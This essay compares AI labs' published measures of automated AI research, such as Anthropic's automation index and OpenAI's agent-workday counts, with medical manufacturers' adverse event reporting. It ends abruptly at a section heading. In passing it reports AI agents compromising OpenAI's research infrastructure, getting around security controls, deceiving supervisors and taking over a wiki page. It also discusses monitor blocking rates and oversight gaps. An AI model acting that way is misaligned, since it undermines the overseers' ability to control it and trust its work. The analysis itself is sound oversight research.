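# What manufacturer-reported safety data teaches about disclosing automated AI research inside labs

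## What is being reported, and why manufacturers' safety data is a useful comparison

Automation of AI research means that AI systems do the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. This is already ordinary practice at the companies that develop the most capable models ("labs"), such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its extent is harder to determine because almost everything the public knows about it comes from self-reports, which are statements a company makes about its own product or activity, based on data that only the company holds.

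Medicine has decades of experience with this kind of evidence. The companies that make drugs, pacemakers and artificial hips also pay for the trials and collect the complaints, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judge the products largely on what those companies submit. Some manufacturers have submitted reports late, slanted them in their own favor, or failed to submit them at all. Inspectors, courts and researchers have uncovered many such cases, and regulators have tried various remedies. AI labs are now beginning to report on their own research under similar conditions, so medicine's experience is a sensible place to look for what goes wrong and what helps.

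### One task, done three ways

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is more detailed. It lists more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement).

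Suppose an engineer finds that a data pipeline has failed. (A data pipeline is the chain of programs that collects text, filters it and turns it into a form on which a model can train.) Working alone, she reads the error logs, guesses at a cause and tests the guess on a small batch. The guess is wrong, so she tries again, and after a day or two she changes a few lines of code and restarts the run. With an AI model to help, she pastes in the error message and gets back some likely causes and a draft of the fix. The work goes faster, but she still decides what to test and reads every line before it goes in. When the AI does the job under supervision, she asks an agent, meaning an AI system that can run programs and act on the results, to find the fault and fix it. The agent reads the logs, runs the tests, writes the fix and gives it to her for approval.

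On Epoch AI's scale, the assisted repair would rate about 2 and the supervised repair 4. A rating of 4 requires a person to supervise, correct and approve. As Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, it does not require her to understand what she approves.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a real case much like the supervised repair. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's model, some text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two to three days that Anthropic says such work normally takes. The story is quite believable, but it is a self-report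 in which Anthropic chose the incident and estimated the normal repair time.

The share of work that AI does is easy to confuse with acceleration, which is how much faster a lab's models improve than they did in a stated earlier period. Suppose AI takes over tasks that used to fill 80% of a lab's time and does them ten times faster, while the remaining 20% takes as long as before. The whole job now takes 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the old time, so the lab moves about 3.6 times as fast. Even with much faster AI, the lab could never move more than five times as fast, because the remaining 20% would still take as long as before, a limit that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses the law to describe a future in which people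 stay closely involved because AI cannot do certain parts of the job. A lab could therefore truthfully report that AI does most of its work while its models improve only modestly faster. A lab can also speed up without any automation by adding chips and staff.

### Why outsiders want to know

Speed is the most obvious reason. AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to an independent group's analysis. Faster progress brings both the technology's benefits and its dangerous uses sooner. Chan and colleagues worry mostly about whether defences will arrive before the attacks they are meant to stop, and whether safety research, which is harder to measure than raw capability, will keep pace. Laws and job retraining take years regardless of how fast a lab moves.

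Human oversight may also weaken. Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a research process needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen this gap because agents produce more code and experiments to check, while the people who used to know the code in detail become less familiar with it. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. They also examined leading open-source AI projects, whose records are public, and found more code coming in and fewer human review comments per line. This is only suggestive about the labs, which may review their private code quite differently. Automation could also narrow the gap, because agents leave extensive logs and a company can monitor them continuously, whereas its human staff would never accept such monitoring.

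Governments have a further reason to want these reports, because they need warning time. Labs often use a new model for their own research before they release it, so the systems outsiders can test may be less advanced than the ones doing the research. Toner and colleagues warn of "strategic surprise", in which research speeds up enormously inside a company, few people outside notice, and the resulting systems suddenly have very large effects once they go into use. The workshop's participants disagreed widely about how likely that is, but broadly agreed that it is possible and worth preparing for.

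Better reporting could establish how much of the work AI does now, under what supervision, and how quickly both are changing. The participants thought that well worth having, even though it would not settle their disagreement. Some expected automation to accelerate itself, others expected it to stall, and each group had ways of explaining away evidence against its view. If models struggle with some task, for example, the second group sees a lasting bottleneck, while the first blames poor software tools that somebody will soon fix.

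### Patchy, voluntary evidence

The January 2026 CSET report's main finding on evidence was that public information about automated AI research is "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Toner and colleagues gave three explanations. Companies often have little incentive to spend money collecting the information. The information they do collect may be commercially sensitive, since how a lab uses AI in its research can be part of its competitive edge. Companies may also share selectively to support a story that attracts investment.

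That last incentive can lead a lab to overstate or understate its figure. An investor may like to hear that AI does much of a lab's research, while a regulator may be alarmed by the same number. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that a lab which admits to highly autonomous models or limited human review could attract public or regulatory scrutiny. So a reader who suspects that a lab has skewed its figure cannot assume she knows in which direction.

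Labs have published considerably more since January. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures on how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and where the computing power goes. Anthropic acknowledges in the page's summary that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". OpenAI has released comparable metrics. The evidence is now less patchy, but disclosure remains largely voluntary, and the labs still decide what to count.

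Outside access has only partly helped. The evaluation organisation METR examined Anthropic's research that autumn with a high degree of access. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative before publication. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and disclose the redactions.

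Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that labs' safety claims are mostly too high-level and imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute, and that scientists outside the companies face a "massive information asymmetry". If she is right, auditors can achieve little until labs make claims specific enough to audit. Medical regulators had an easier task because they could prescribe what manufacturers had to submit and in what form.

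### The two streams of manufacturer data

A manufacturer of drugs or high-risk devices sends regulators two quite different kinds of safety data.

Before a product is approved, the company usually designs and pays for a trial in which doctors give the product to some patients and a placebo or an existing treatment to others, then record what happens to each group. The company, or a contractor it hires, assembles the results and submits them to the regulator, which decides whether the product may go on sale. A great deal of money depends on that decision, so the company gains from any choice that makes the product look safer or more effective. Without falsifying any numbers, it can choose a weak treatment for comparison or emphasise the outcome with the best result.

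Adverse event reports cover products already on sale. An adverse event is harm that a patient suffers after using a drug or device, whether or not the product caused it. The report typically begins when a patient, doctor or hospital notices something wrong and tells the manufacturer. The manufacturer opens a complaint file, investigates and decides whether the rules require it to tell the regulator. Patients and doctors can also report to the regulator directly, but in the United States most reports come through the company. Regulators call this passive surveillance, because they wait for someone to send a report. The company benefits from staying silent or delaying, since every serious report makes a warning label, recall or lawsuit more likely, and a product that appears safe keeps selling. Regulators therefore set reporting deadlines, but companies do not always meet them.

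Regulators still need manufacturers' safety reports after approving a device. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory affairs professionals, summarises a study in the medical journal *JAMA*. More than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over a decade had serious recalls, and the recalled devices had no consistent characteristics that might have identified them beforehand. These recalls are not evidence that manufacturers misrepresented their trial results, because even an honest trial that follows a few hundred patients for two years will miss a part that wears out in the fifth year. But a regulator who relied on trial data alone would have missed many problems.

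### Accuracy and completeness

Suppose a device maker has ten complaints on file that it should report, and it reports seven with every detail correct.

To check whether the seven reports are true, an auditor traces each one back to its source records, the original documents behind a reported figure, such as patient charts or letters from hospitals. The company scores seven out of seven on this accuracy check. A completeness check starts from the complaint file instead and tests whether the company sent everything reportable. On that check, the company scores seven out of ten. The three missing complaints might be trivial, or they might be the three deaths. Even a careful accuracy check could never have found them, because it covers only what the company chose to send.

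Even the completeness check covers only the events in the manufacturer's own files. Suppose forty patients suffered reportable harm, ten of them complained to the manufacturer, and the manufacturer reported seven of those ten. A perfect audit of its records would give a reporting rate of 70%, but the true rate is 17.5%. Measuring underreporting, the gap between the events that occurred and those reported, requires a second source that the manufacturer does not control, such as hospital records.

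The same problem applies to a lab. If a lab reports that its agents got around a security control seven times last quarter, an outsider could read the logs of those seven incidents and confirm that the account is accurate. To learn whether there were others, the outsider would have to search the logs of all the agents' work. Those logs may well be better for such a search than any hospital's records, because agents write down so much as they work, but the outsider may not get permission to search them.

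### Where the comparison starts

When a pacemaker fails early, the patient and the surgeon who replaces it usually find out. Either can tell the FDA, a lawyer or a newspaper, regardless of what the manufacturer reports. Regulators and researchers can catch a company that conceals complaints largely because the harm happens to people outside the company.

Almost nobody outside a lab can see its research process. Outsiders can test the finished models, though often only after the lab has been using them for some time. But as Anthropic acknowledges, public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Researchers sometimes post candid remarks, which are useful but not systematic.

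A lab's account of its automated research probably resembles trial data more than adverse event reports, because the company decides what to measure and over what period, takes the measurements, keeps the source records and has a stake in the result. In one of Anthropic's published measures, a Claude model judges whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded. The resemblance is imperfect, and a full test has to wait for the medical evidence, but it changes what to look for. Readers of adverse event reports usually worry about missing cases, while readers of trial data also have to ask who chose the comparison and what the result would have been with a different one.

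Some of what a lab might disclose does look more like a complaint file, especially incidents in which an agent deceived its supervisors or damaged an experiment. When such an incident stays inside the lab's systems, usually only its employees and any evaluators it has let in can notice it.

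## What Anthropic and OpenAI have published about AI doing their research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reported how much of the company's research is done by AI, and Anthropic published its own figures eleven days later. News coverage tended to pick one number from each. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, and Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. Both companies described their methods, so readers can work out what went into each number and how easily it could have been different.

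### Anthropic's automation index

To estimate how much of its research AI does, Anthropic first listed the tasks its researchers do. For each week of July 2026, it drew a random sample of 20% of the relevant staff. A Claude agent read internal records of their work, including Slack messages and other documents, and extracted about 15,000 tasks. Anthropic sorted these into a tree of 542 "nodes", or kinds of task, in which broad kinds contain narrower ones. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports 378 nodes at the finest level in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*.

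Claude next investigated how people carried out each kind of task and how much of it AI did. A separate Claude model, acting as judge, assigned an automation level from AL0 to AL5 on Epoch AI's scale. At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large chunks of the task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and fits the pieces together. Level 4, "leads", covers work like the supervised pipeline repair, and level 5 is full autonomy.

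The judge put 26% of the work at "leads" in August, against less than 1% in February. It found no work at level 5.

The random sampling is a real strength because Anthropic could not choose which employees to include, whereas it chose the story of the crashing training jobs because it was a good story. The reliance on written records is more worrying. Fixing a script leaves code changes, logs and messages, but an hour spent arguing at a whiteboard about what to try next may leave one line in Slack, or nothing. The unrecorded work is probably also the least automated, in which case the index is too high. A task list drawn from July's records may also describe February's work less well, which would affect the comparison between the two months.

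Anthropic checked the judge by asking staff to rate tasks too. The judge's rating exactly matched the employee's 59% of the time, while pairs of employees agreed with each other only 35% of the time. A judge can agree with people more often than they agree among themselves. For example, if four employees rate a task 2, 3, 3 and 4, a judge's rating of 3 matches half of them, but only one of the six pairs of employees agrees.

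The check is fairly reassuring about the judge but less so about the scale. If the people who do the work usually disagree about its level, there may be no precise share to measure. The direction in which the judge's ratings differed from the staff's in the other 41% of cases also matters. A Claude model is rating the contribution of Claude models, and if its ratings were usually higher than the staff's, the headline share would be too high even with decent overall agreement.

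### How the cutoff and the weights change the headline

Anthropic's 26% is the share of work at level 4 or above. The share of the same month's work would be zero if the cutoff were one level higher, at full autonomy, and over 90%, according to IT之家, if it were one level lower, at "collaborates".

This means that roughly 64% of the work is rated level 3, just below the line, so small error rates there have a large effect on the measured share above it. Suppose the judge mistakes one in ten level 3 tasks for level 4, and one in ten level 4 tasks for level 3. These errors would not cancel out, because there is far more work at level 3 than at level 4. A measured share of 26% would then correspond to a true share of about 21%. The judge would correctly keep about 19 of those 21 points and wrongly add about 7 from the 69% of work that was really at level 3. The error rate is hypothetical, but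 it is not unreasonably high given that staff agreed on only 35% of ratings.

The headline also depends on how much each task counts. Imagine a lab with four kinds of work, and three reasonable ways of weighting them:

| Kind of work | Level | Share of tasks | Share of human hours | Share of text written by agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing code and data pipelines | 4 | 40% | 15% | 60% |
| Watching training runs | 4 | 10% | 5% | 10% |
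| Designing and analysing experiments | 3 | 40% | 50% | 28% |
| Choosing research directions | 2 | 10% | 30% | 2% |
| **Total at level 4 or above** | | **50%** | **20%** | **70%** |
| **Total at level 3 or above** | | **90%** | **70%** | **98%** |

The lab could truthfully report that AI leads 20%, 50% or 70% of its research, depending on how it weights the work. Counting tasks gives a five-minute fix the same weight as a month of experimental design. Counting text gives more weight to whatever agents write about at length. Weighting by current human hours comes closest to showing what still limits the lab's speed, but people stop spending time on a task once AI takes it over. The task's weight then shrinks as its level of automation rises, so the lab could automate a great deal without its index moving much.

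Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective" and points out a deeper problem, which is that any such list takes its tasks from the way people do research now. AI systems may not need to do all of these tasks (Epoch's example is writing a memo of key takeaways, which agents might replace with some other way of communicating), and they may make progress in ways that no one has listed.

The choice of cutoff matters even more for forecasts. Suppose 100 equally weighted tasks were all at level 3 in February, and 26 of them had reached level 4 by August. The share that AI leads would have jumped from zero to 26%, while the average level would have risen only from 3.0 to 3.26. At that pace, the average would take more than three more years to reach level 5. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd, who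 extrapolated the share from Anthropic's data. Todd concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to full automation by the end of that year. A projection from the average level could give a much later date from the same ratings, though Todd may be right, and Mowshowitz notes that other methods give dates similar to his.

### OpenAI's count of agent time

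OpenAI measured its agents' running time in "agent-workdays" of eight hours. In mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was below the total human working time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the 3.1 figure into 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, including time from agents running in parallel and from subagents that other agents start.

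Running time measures activity. If a researcher sets three agents on the same bug overnight and each runs for eight hours, that counts as three agent-workdays, whether or not any agent finds the bug. A model that did the same work in half the time would halve the figure.

OpenAI also reported that the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices it charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. This spread suggests that heavy users account for much of the 3.1, which is an average across the whole organisation and may be far from the typical researcher's experience. "Researcher" here means everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

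To find out what the agents were doing, OpenAI sorted the tokens they produced (the word fragments in which models read and write) into the categories of Epoch AI's task list. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set research priorities, but it is weak evidence because planning takes few words. An agent could propose the quarter's most important experiment in two sentences, which would barely change the token counts.

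An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person, and success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

Two features of this measure probably inflate the agents' success rate. OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes, which are likely to include much open-ended research, where it can take weeks to learn whether an idea worked. Researchers also choose what to delegate, so the rate can rise as they learn which tasks agents handle well, even if the agents don't improve. But researchers also delegate harder work as they come to trust the agents, which lowers the rate. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for these changes in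 delegation.

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company noted that its computing power had also grown considerably. It warned that the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck, and that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its metrics. It called its measurements preliminary and said they covered most but not all use of agents.

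OpenAI found that posts had declined in an internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help. Several teams had also seen attendance fall at the office hours they held for researchers with broken experiments, and one had stopped holding them. The post count deserves more attention than it got, because nobody set up the channel to measure automation and so nobody had a reason to design it to produce an impressive number. But OpenAI chose to publish the count, and might not have done so if posts had increased.

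In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal, set the previous autumn, of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wrote this definition itself and judged, "according to our measurements", that it had met the goal.

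### Oversight and computing power

Anthropic also uses automated systems to monitor its agents. One checks their actions before they happen and can block them. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that this monitor had blocked roughly one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in the month. A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. A person reviews the 50 or so with the highest priority.

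A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. This is the completeness problem again, since the rate counts only the actions that the monitor recognised as dangerous. A better test would be to plant dangerous actions and count how many the monitor stops.

Anthropic measured how much computing power went to safety research and how much to other AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. It cautioned that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, so the safety share does not directly measure the company's effort on safety. A single week is also a short period for a company that trains large models in bursts. Still, computing power is easier to verify than the automation index. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company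 as calling it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An auditor can in principle count chips and read schedules without having to judge whether Claude "led" a piece of work.

It would still be hard to label work as either safety or ordinary development. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. From then until 6 August, most of the computing it devoted to reinforcement learning on its Astra models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. (Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model learns from trial and feedback.) A company could reasonably count those runs as safety work, because they were meant to make the research safer, or as ordinary development, because the training could not resume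 without them.

OpenAI's data also show that a total can hide the effect of restricting one group of models. On 7 August the company placed further restrictions on Astra because of the model's possible cyber capabilities. In the following week the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, enough to make up about 85% of the loss. The total across the workloads that OpenAI analysed therefore barely changed. The Astra figures alone would have made research seem to have slowed much more than it had.

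### Why nobody can compare the two labs

Anthropic applied Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale to its own task list. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's task categories but didn't publish the share of work at each level. Anthropic's 26% is a fraction of research work, while OpenAI's 3.1 is a ratio of hours, and no formula converts one into the other. A lab could run 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday with every agent under close direction, so that AI led none of the work. Another lab could give a quarter of its tasks to very fast agents and record almost no agent time.

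OpenAI's intervention counts also don't help to place its work on the scale. A task in which a researcher steps in once might belong at level 4 if she only corrects the agent, because Epoch AI's definition of "leads" allows for a person who corrects course, but it belongs at level 3 if she makes the crucial decision.

Anthropic has since published a figure closer in kind to OpenAI's. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the hours worked by interactive AI agents outnumbered employees' hours by 6 to 1. Comparing this with OpenAI's 3.1 does not show which company was more automated, or by how much, because Wilmers and colleagues studied employment across Anthropic, including sales and contracts, while OpenAI counted only its research organisation. Their figure also covers "interactive" agents, a category that OpenAI did not use.

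The two labs now have one published measure in common, their models' pretraining loss over time. It measures how well a model predicts text before it goes through reinforcement learning. OpenAI published its curve in November, and Kaplan (2026) responded in December with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. These releases show that rival labs can publish the same sensitive number when they want to. However, pretraining loss describes the models, not the research that produced them. A faster fall could come from AI researchers, human researchers or more chips, and the measure leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning.

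### What staff believe about their own speed

Asking researchers whether AI speeds up their work is a simpler method, but people can be badly wrong about it. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who brought 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

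The slowdown no longer holds, because the tools have improved so much. When METR published an update in February 2026, developers returning from the original trial were taking about 18% less time with AI, although the uncertainty range included no effect. METR suspected that the real gain was larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and some did not submit the tasks on which they expected it to help most. The 2025 trial still matters because developers who had just finished the work misjudged AI's effect on their speed by almost 40 percentage points, believing it had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

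Anthropic's best-known staff estimate comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people in its research teams. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because of METR's research and partly because many respondents may not have thought hard about the question, but it found the overall claim plausible.

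Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes both the fourfold figure and how Anthropic gets from faster staff to faster progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress this way would take an uplift about ten times as large as the one it observed. Combined with the fourfold estimate, that implies employees would have to work some 40 times as fast to double progress. Redwood guesses that about five times as fast would be enough, and it cites a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project that suggests roughly eight.

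Both sides accept that progress speeds up less than staff do, because experiments need chips and a researcher who writes code four times as fast may wait longer for her results. They disagree about how severe this limit is. On Redwood's view, employees who really worked four times as fast would bring the lab close to doubling its pace, while on Anthropic's they would make a fairly small difference. A reader therefore needs both an estimate of how much faster staff work and a way to convert it into the pace of progress, and in spring 2026 there was little public evidence for either. In its outside assessment that autumn, METR looked at the pace of progress more directly.

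Anthropic also reported that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. The introduction to the same article uses a different baseline, comparing current output with the whole period from 2021 to 2025, although output per engineer had already begun to climb in 2025. Figures for the share of code that Claude writes also depend on what is counted. Anthropic's leaders had publicly said 90% or more, including scripts and experimental code, while the article's figure of more than 80% covers only code merged into production.

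Redwood Research argued in October 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write a lot of code of very little value. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the estimate may well be out of date, but the reasoning still applies to some of Anthropic's examples. In April 2026 Claude delivered over 800 fixes that sharply reduced a class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic presents this as work that would not have happened without AI, so although the fixes were worth having, they did not save Anthropic four years of an engineer's time.

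The choice of examples mattered even more in Anthropic's test of research judgement. The company found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Anthropic disclosed both results and said that the main test was not a like-for-like comparison of people and models, but a less scrupulous company could have published only the 64% without stating anything false.

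Individual success stories are even weaker evidence. METR (2026) observed in July that AI's contributions to research are hard to measure against human effort, and that people tend to report the successes.

### Reasons to overstate and reasons to understate

OpenAI sells agents by the token, so it has an obvious commercial interest in showing that its best engineers use thousands of dollars' worth a day. It cited its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in an essay about what customers can afford to do as models improve. Shortly after noting that usage-based pricing lets customers spend more, OpenAI presented its own research team as an example of how more capable AI makes more work worth doing.

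Investors are another audience for what the labs publish. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) summarises a Guardian story in which outside researchers questioned the motives and framing of Anthropic's employment study, published when the company was expected to list its shares within weeks. This gives readers reason to ask whether Anthropic would have published a study that found little change, but it does not show that the study was wrong.

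A lab may also want high figures for political reasons. Anthropic released its automation index days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI, and the index's rise from under 1% to 26% in six months supports that call. Amodei may well have made the call because of such data, but outsiders would have difficulty telling whether the figures were sincere or exaggerated to support it.

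The pressure to understate comes mainly from safety rules, including those that labs write for themselves. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research, and a lab that crosses such a threshold must take extra precautions or explain why it has not. In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that it had not reached its early warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Legal duties tied to similar thresholds would add to the pressure, as would embarrassment, since a lab that says more about its agents may also have to disclose more of what they have done wrong. Fortune noted that in the days before OpenAI's report, evidence had emerged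 of a group of the company's agents taking over a German wiki page, an incident OpenAI had failed to disclose.

These pressures act on different numbers, so they do not cancel out. Investors and customers notice the share of code that AI writes, the hours agents work and the productivity multiples staff report, so a lab has most reason to be generous with those figures. Safety thresholds usually depend on acceleration, or on whether AI can replace researchers, and a lab has reason to be strict in judging those. The dispute with Redwood shows how much discretion this leaves a lab. Anthropic could find a fourfold gain in staff output plausible and also conclude that its overall progress was nowhere near doubling, because it made its own estimate of how one leads to the other. Both may have been its best estimates, but a company that wanted to impress investors without alarming regulators would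 have published much the same numbers.

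## Adverse event reports that arrive late, misfiled or not at all

On paper, a company that makes pacemakers or insulin pumps has far less discretion over its safety reporting than an AI lab. Federal regulations (21 CFR Part 803) set out which events the company must report to the FDA and how soon. The FDA published the first version of the rule in 1984, and enough reports have come in since then for researchers to measure how well companies comply.

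### When a manufacturer has to report

The eCFR section *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires a manufacturer to report when information from any source reasonably suggests that one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause a death or serious injury. A serious injury is one that threatens the patient's life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage.

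Suppose an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, stops without sounding its alarm. A nurse notices within a minute and swaps the pump, so the patient is unharmed. The company still has to report the failure, because the next patient might be alone when a pump fails this way.

Now suppose the nurse mentions the pump only to the company's sales representative. Under the definitions in eCFR's *Medical Device Reporting*, a company "becomes aware" of an event when an employee acquires information that reasonably suggests a reportable event has occurred. The company therefore has 30 calendar days from that conversation to report the event. It cannot wait for its engineers to take the pump apart, although it must send a supplementary report if they find something new.

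The deadline shrinks to five working days if the event calls for remedial action, such as a recall, to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has asked in writing for five-day reports. FindLaw's *Generally, what are the reporting requirements that apply to me?* reproduces both conditions from the regulations.

The threshold is deliberately low, since the company doesn't have to believe its pump was at fault. But the company also decides what the information "reasonably suggests" and whether a repeat "would be likely" to hurt someone. A manufacturer that assumes nurses will always notice a stopped pump could persuade itself it has nothing to report.

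Drug companies have 15 calendar days to report an event that is both serious and unexpected, meaning that the drug's current label does not list it. They can leave other events, including serious ones already on the label, for a periodic report, which is due every quarter for the first three years after approval and usually once a year after that. The device rule does not distinguish between new and known problems, so a company has to report a familiar failure individually every time it happens, and the FDA receives a great many nearly identical device reports.

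### How a report reaches the public

The manufacturer files its report electronically. FDA staff then remove trade secrets, confidential business information, patients' personal details, and the identities of the hospital and the person who reported the event. The rest goes into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). FDA receives over two million reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*.

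Hospitals must also report some events, but over 95% of the reports in MAUDE come from manufacturers (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). Each report gets its own record, even when several describe the same event, so a single failed pump could appear four times if the manufacturer, distributor, hospital and patient all report it.

MAUDE also does not show which reports fall under the five-day rule, as MedTech Dive points out. Outsiders can check whether companies meet the 30-day deadline, but not the five-day deadline for the most urgent events.

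### How late the reports are

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) applied the 30-day check to 4,432,548 manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. For each report, the study counted the days between the date the manufacturer said it learned of the event and the date the FDA received the report.

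| Time from the company's notice to the FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

About 13.6% of the reports were late, and two-thirds of those took more than six months. BMJ Group's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, says over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but that figure includes undated reports as well as late ones. TechTarget's *Medical device report delays raise safety concerns* says nearly a third of manufacturers report late, which the study did not find. Because companies left the date blank on some reports, the true share of late reports can only be narrowed to between 13.6%, if every undated report was on time, and 29%, if none was.

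Companies were quicker to report deaths than other events. About 7% of death reports were late, compared with 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports. But companies were late more often with high-risk devices than with low-risk ones (22.4% compared with 6.9%, among reports with usable dates).

More than half of the late reports came from three manufacturers and 13 devices, out of some 3,000 manufacturers and 88,000 devices in the study. The average is therefore a poor guide to a typical company. ICIJ's *How medical device harm is concealed* quotes AdvaMed, the industry's largest US trade group, as disputing that device makers fail to report harm properly. The concentration of late reports suggests that AdvaMed may be right about many of its members. It also means that a regulator could remove much of the problem by pursuing a few firms.

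The study could not establish why those firms were late. In MAUDE, a company that ignored its complaints for a year would look much the same as one that searched its old files, found thousands of events it should have reported and submitted them all at once. Treating the two alike would wrongly punish the second company for reporting the events it had missed.

Everhart and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit. The manufacturer supplies the date on which it learned of the event, so the measure of lateness is partly self-reported. If the sales representative heard about the pump in March and the complaints department wrote down a date in May, a report sent in June would count as on time. Only someone with access to the company's records could find the discrepancy. Anyone can check the calculation, though, because *Data and Code for "Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers"*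 (Everhart, 2025) provides the files needed to repeat it.

The study also could not measure how much harm the delays caused, but an example shows how they could cause it. Suppose a faulty part causes ten reportable events a month, and FDA reviewers would notice a cluster once they had thirty reports. If each report takes a month to arrive, they have thirty after about four months. If each takes six months, they have thirty after about nine, and the fault affects another fifty patients in the meantime.

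Drug companies miss their shorter deadline at a similar rate. *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined about 1.6 million reports subject to the 15-day rule and found that roughly one in ten arrived late. Reports of patients' deaths were late more often than other reports, the reverse of the pattern for devices. Deaths may take longer to investigate, but the rule allows no extra time for that, and the 15-day deadline is meant for events such as unexpected deaths.

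### Deaths filed as something else

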